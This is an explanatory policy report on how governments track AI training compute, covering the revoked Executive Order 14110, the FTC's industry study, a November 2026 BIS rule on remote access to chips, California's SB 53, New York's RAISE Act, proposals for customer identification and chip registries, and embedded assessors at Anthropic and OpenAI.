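President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government their training plans, their safety test results, and who held the trained models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters. American cloud companies were to identify foreign customers that trained highly capable models and report them to the Secretary of Commerce.

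The government could have roughly checked these reports against each other, because one set described training runs and another described chips. But cloud companies did not have to name their American customers, so officials could not have told which developer was using which cluster. Clusters below the reporting size were also exempt. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, half that size, could perform a run at California's threshold in about two months at 40% utilisation.

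In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for customer checks by cloud companies and for quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. It had not finished either set of rules when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

American agencies can still get some records under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission may order companies to answer questions for an industry study without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its staff used the answers in a 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The commission could use a similar order to ask cloud companies for each customer's GPU-hours. The study took a year, so this method suits occasional investigations better than regular checks.

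### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, American export controls restricted who could buy advanced chips but generally not who could rent them. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that nobody could sell to it in China.

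BIS issued a rule to close this gap, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the American government's official term for AI.) The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS issued it without first asking for public comments, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

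A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold.

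The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect owners. To comply, a cloud company needs to know who its customers are, who owns them and how much capacity each one has. General export regulations already require companies to keep transaction records for five years and produce them if BIS asks.

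A data centre that starts to serve one of these customers above the threshold after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. A cloud company that relies on this exemption will want evidence of what its customer is running.

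An auditor could use these ownership files to find out who is behind a shell company that rents chips. They would be much less useful for checking OpenAI or Anthropic. Once a cloud company has established that a customer has no parent in a listed country, the licence requirement doesn't apply, even if the customer leaves training runs out of its declaration. The requirement also depends on how much capacity a customer can use, but a reconciliation needs both the capacity and the hours of use.

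Chips count together towards the BIS threshold if they are in one data centre or in several networked to work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider serving Chinese and other affected customers from separate capacity, and suggests that companies comment on how BIS adds up capacity. A customer might also rent 750 H100s from each of eleven unrelated cloud companies. Each supplier would be under the BIS threshold unless BIS treated their sites as linked, but the 8,250 chips together could complete a training run at California's threshold in a year.

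BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exporters' reports could help locate chips that a seller bills to one country and ships to another, as Nvidia did with its Singapore orders.

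American export law still applies to chips after they leave the country, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose obligations on a data centre in Malaysia that the European Commission could not. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The United States could require cloud companies abroad to report GPU-hours as a condition of their chip licences.

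### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They don't have to disclose in any of these documents how much compute they used or which chips they have. The law covers developers above a compute threshold, and each developer works out for itself whether it has crossed it.

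SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who noticed an unexplained cloud bill would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identifying the company and its main owners. An auditor could use the statement to find investors that also supply the developer with computing. The statement would not reveal a sister company with its own cluster, because it covers ownership of the developer, not of the chips.

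### Proposals for fuller reporting

Researchers have proposed ways to collect the information these laws leave out. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers. Heim and other colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), suggest that cloud companies also help regulators verify what those customers do. Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study with three others, so its favourable view of these ideas is not independent support. Shavit's monitoring system would include a registry of chip owners, and proposed treaties would have governments report to one another.

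| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Cloud companies | The identity and owners of customers above a compute threshold | The national government |
| Workload reports | Cloud companies | The type and size of large workloads | A regulator |
| Chip registry | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Who holds each chip | A government or an international body |
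| Treaty | Governments | Chips, sites and large training runs in their country | Other governments or an international inspectorate |

Customer identification resembles the checks that banks make to prevent money laundering. Erben and colleagues note that some schemes might also require customers to say what they want the computing for. A developer may object to telling Google or Amazon about its plans, because both companies train their own models. Identifying customers should cost little if the threshold is high. At $2 an hour, a customer that rents 800 H100s for a year pays about $14 million, and a cloud company will usually already know a customer that large. Customers that want to stay hidden could move to a country without the scheme, so it would work better if several governments adopted it.

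Workload reports would give an auditor more information, but they raise greater concerns about trade secrets. A summary of how many connected chips a customer had, and for how long, reveals little more than the bill does. Erben and colleagues suggest analysing more detailed activity data from clusters or individual servers, perhaps with a machine-learning classifier, to distinguish training from serving customers or from scientific computing. A competitor could use such data to learn how large a new model is or when training finished. A regulator could ask for the summary from every large customer and for the detailed data only where the summary doesn't match the declaration.

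A chip registry would reveal each company's computing capacity, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know, though not what anyone computed. It would also be expensive to keep accurate, since owners would have to report every resale and inspectors would have to check that the chips were where the registry listed them. Shavit's full design adds logging on the chips and regular inspection of the logs. According to Erben and colleagues, the technology for this is not available yet, and governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world would have to cooperate.

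Regulators could start more simply by mapping large clusters from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales. Satellite images and energy data might reveal undeclared clusters. Because such monitoring is intrusive, Erben and colleagues would keep it as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

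Under a treaty, a developer would probably report to its own government, which would pass the figures to the other governments, as happens with nuclear material. A government might then help its own developers hide a run. Foreign chip sellers' records would provide a check, as suppliers' records did in Iraq, but they would not cover chips the country made itself. Governments would also worry that a rival's inspectors could steal model designs or learn about military work, so a treaty might have to limit inspectors to serial numbers and hours, and keep them away from contracts and code.

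### Embedded assessors

Developers can also give outsiders access by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

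Employee-level access does not necessarily include financial records. An engineer may see job logs and research plans, but companies usually restrict invoices, supplier contracts and bank payments to finance staff. OpenAI's assessors could examine those records only if the agreed scope included them. Comparing the assessors to bank examiners overstates their access to financial records, because examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's books.

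METR's staff are probably better than an accountant at judging whether a job labelled as an experiment was really a training run, but an accountant would be better at finding an undisclosed cloud account. To allow a reconciliation, the agreement would have to give an assessor or an accounting firm access to the ledger, the capacity contracts and affiliates' accounts.

The assessor would also need permission to write to suppliers. Cloud contracts usually contain confidentiality terms, so a supplier may refuse to answer without the developer's consent. A developer could avoid this problem by authorising every cloud company, reseller and lessor in advance to tell the assessor how many GPU-hours it had supplied. Suppliers will want to keep their prices secret, but they could black those out, because the assessor needs to know only which chips were supplied, on what dates and for how many hours.
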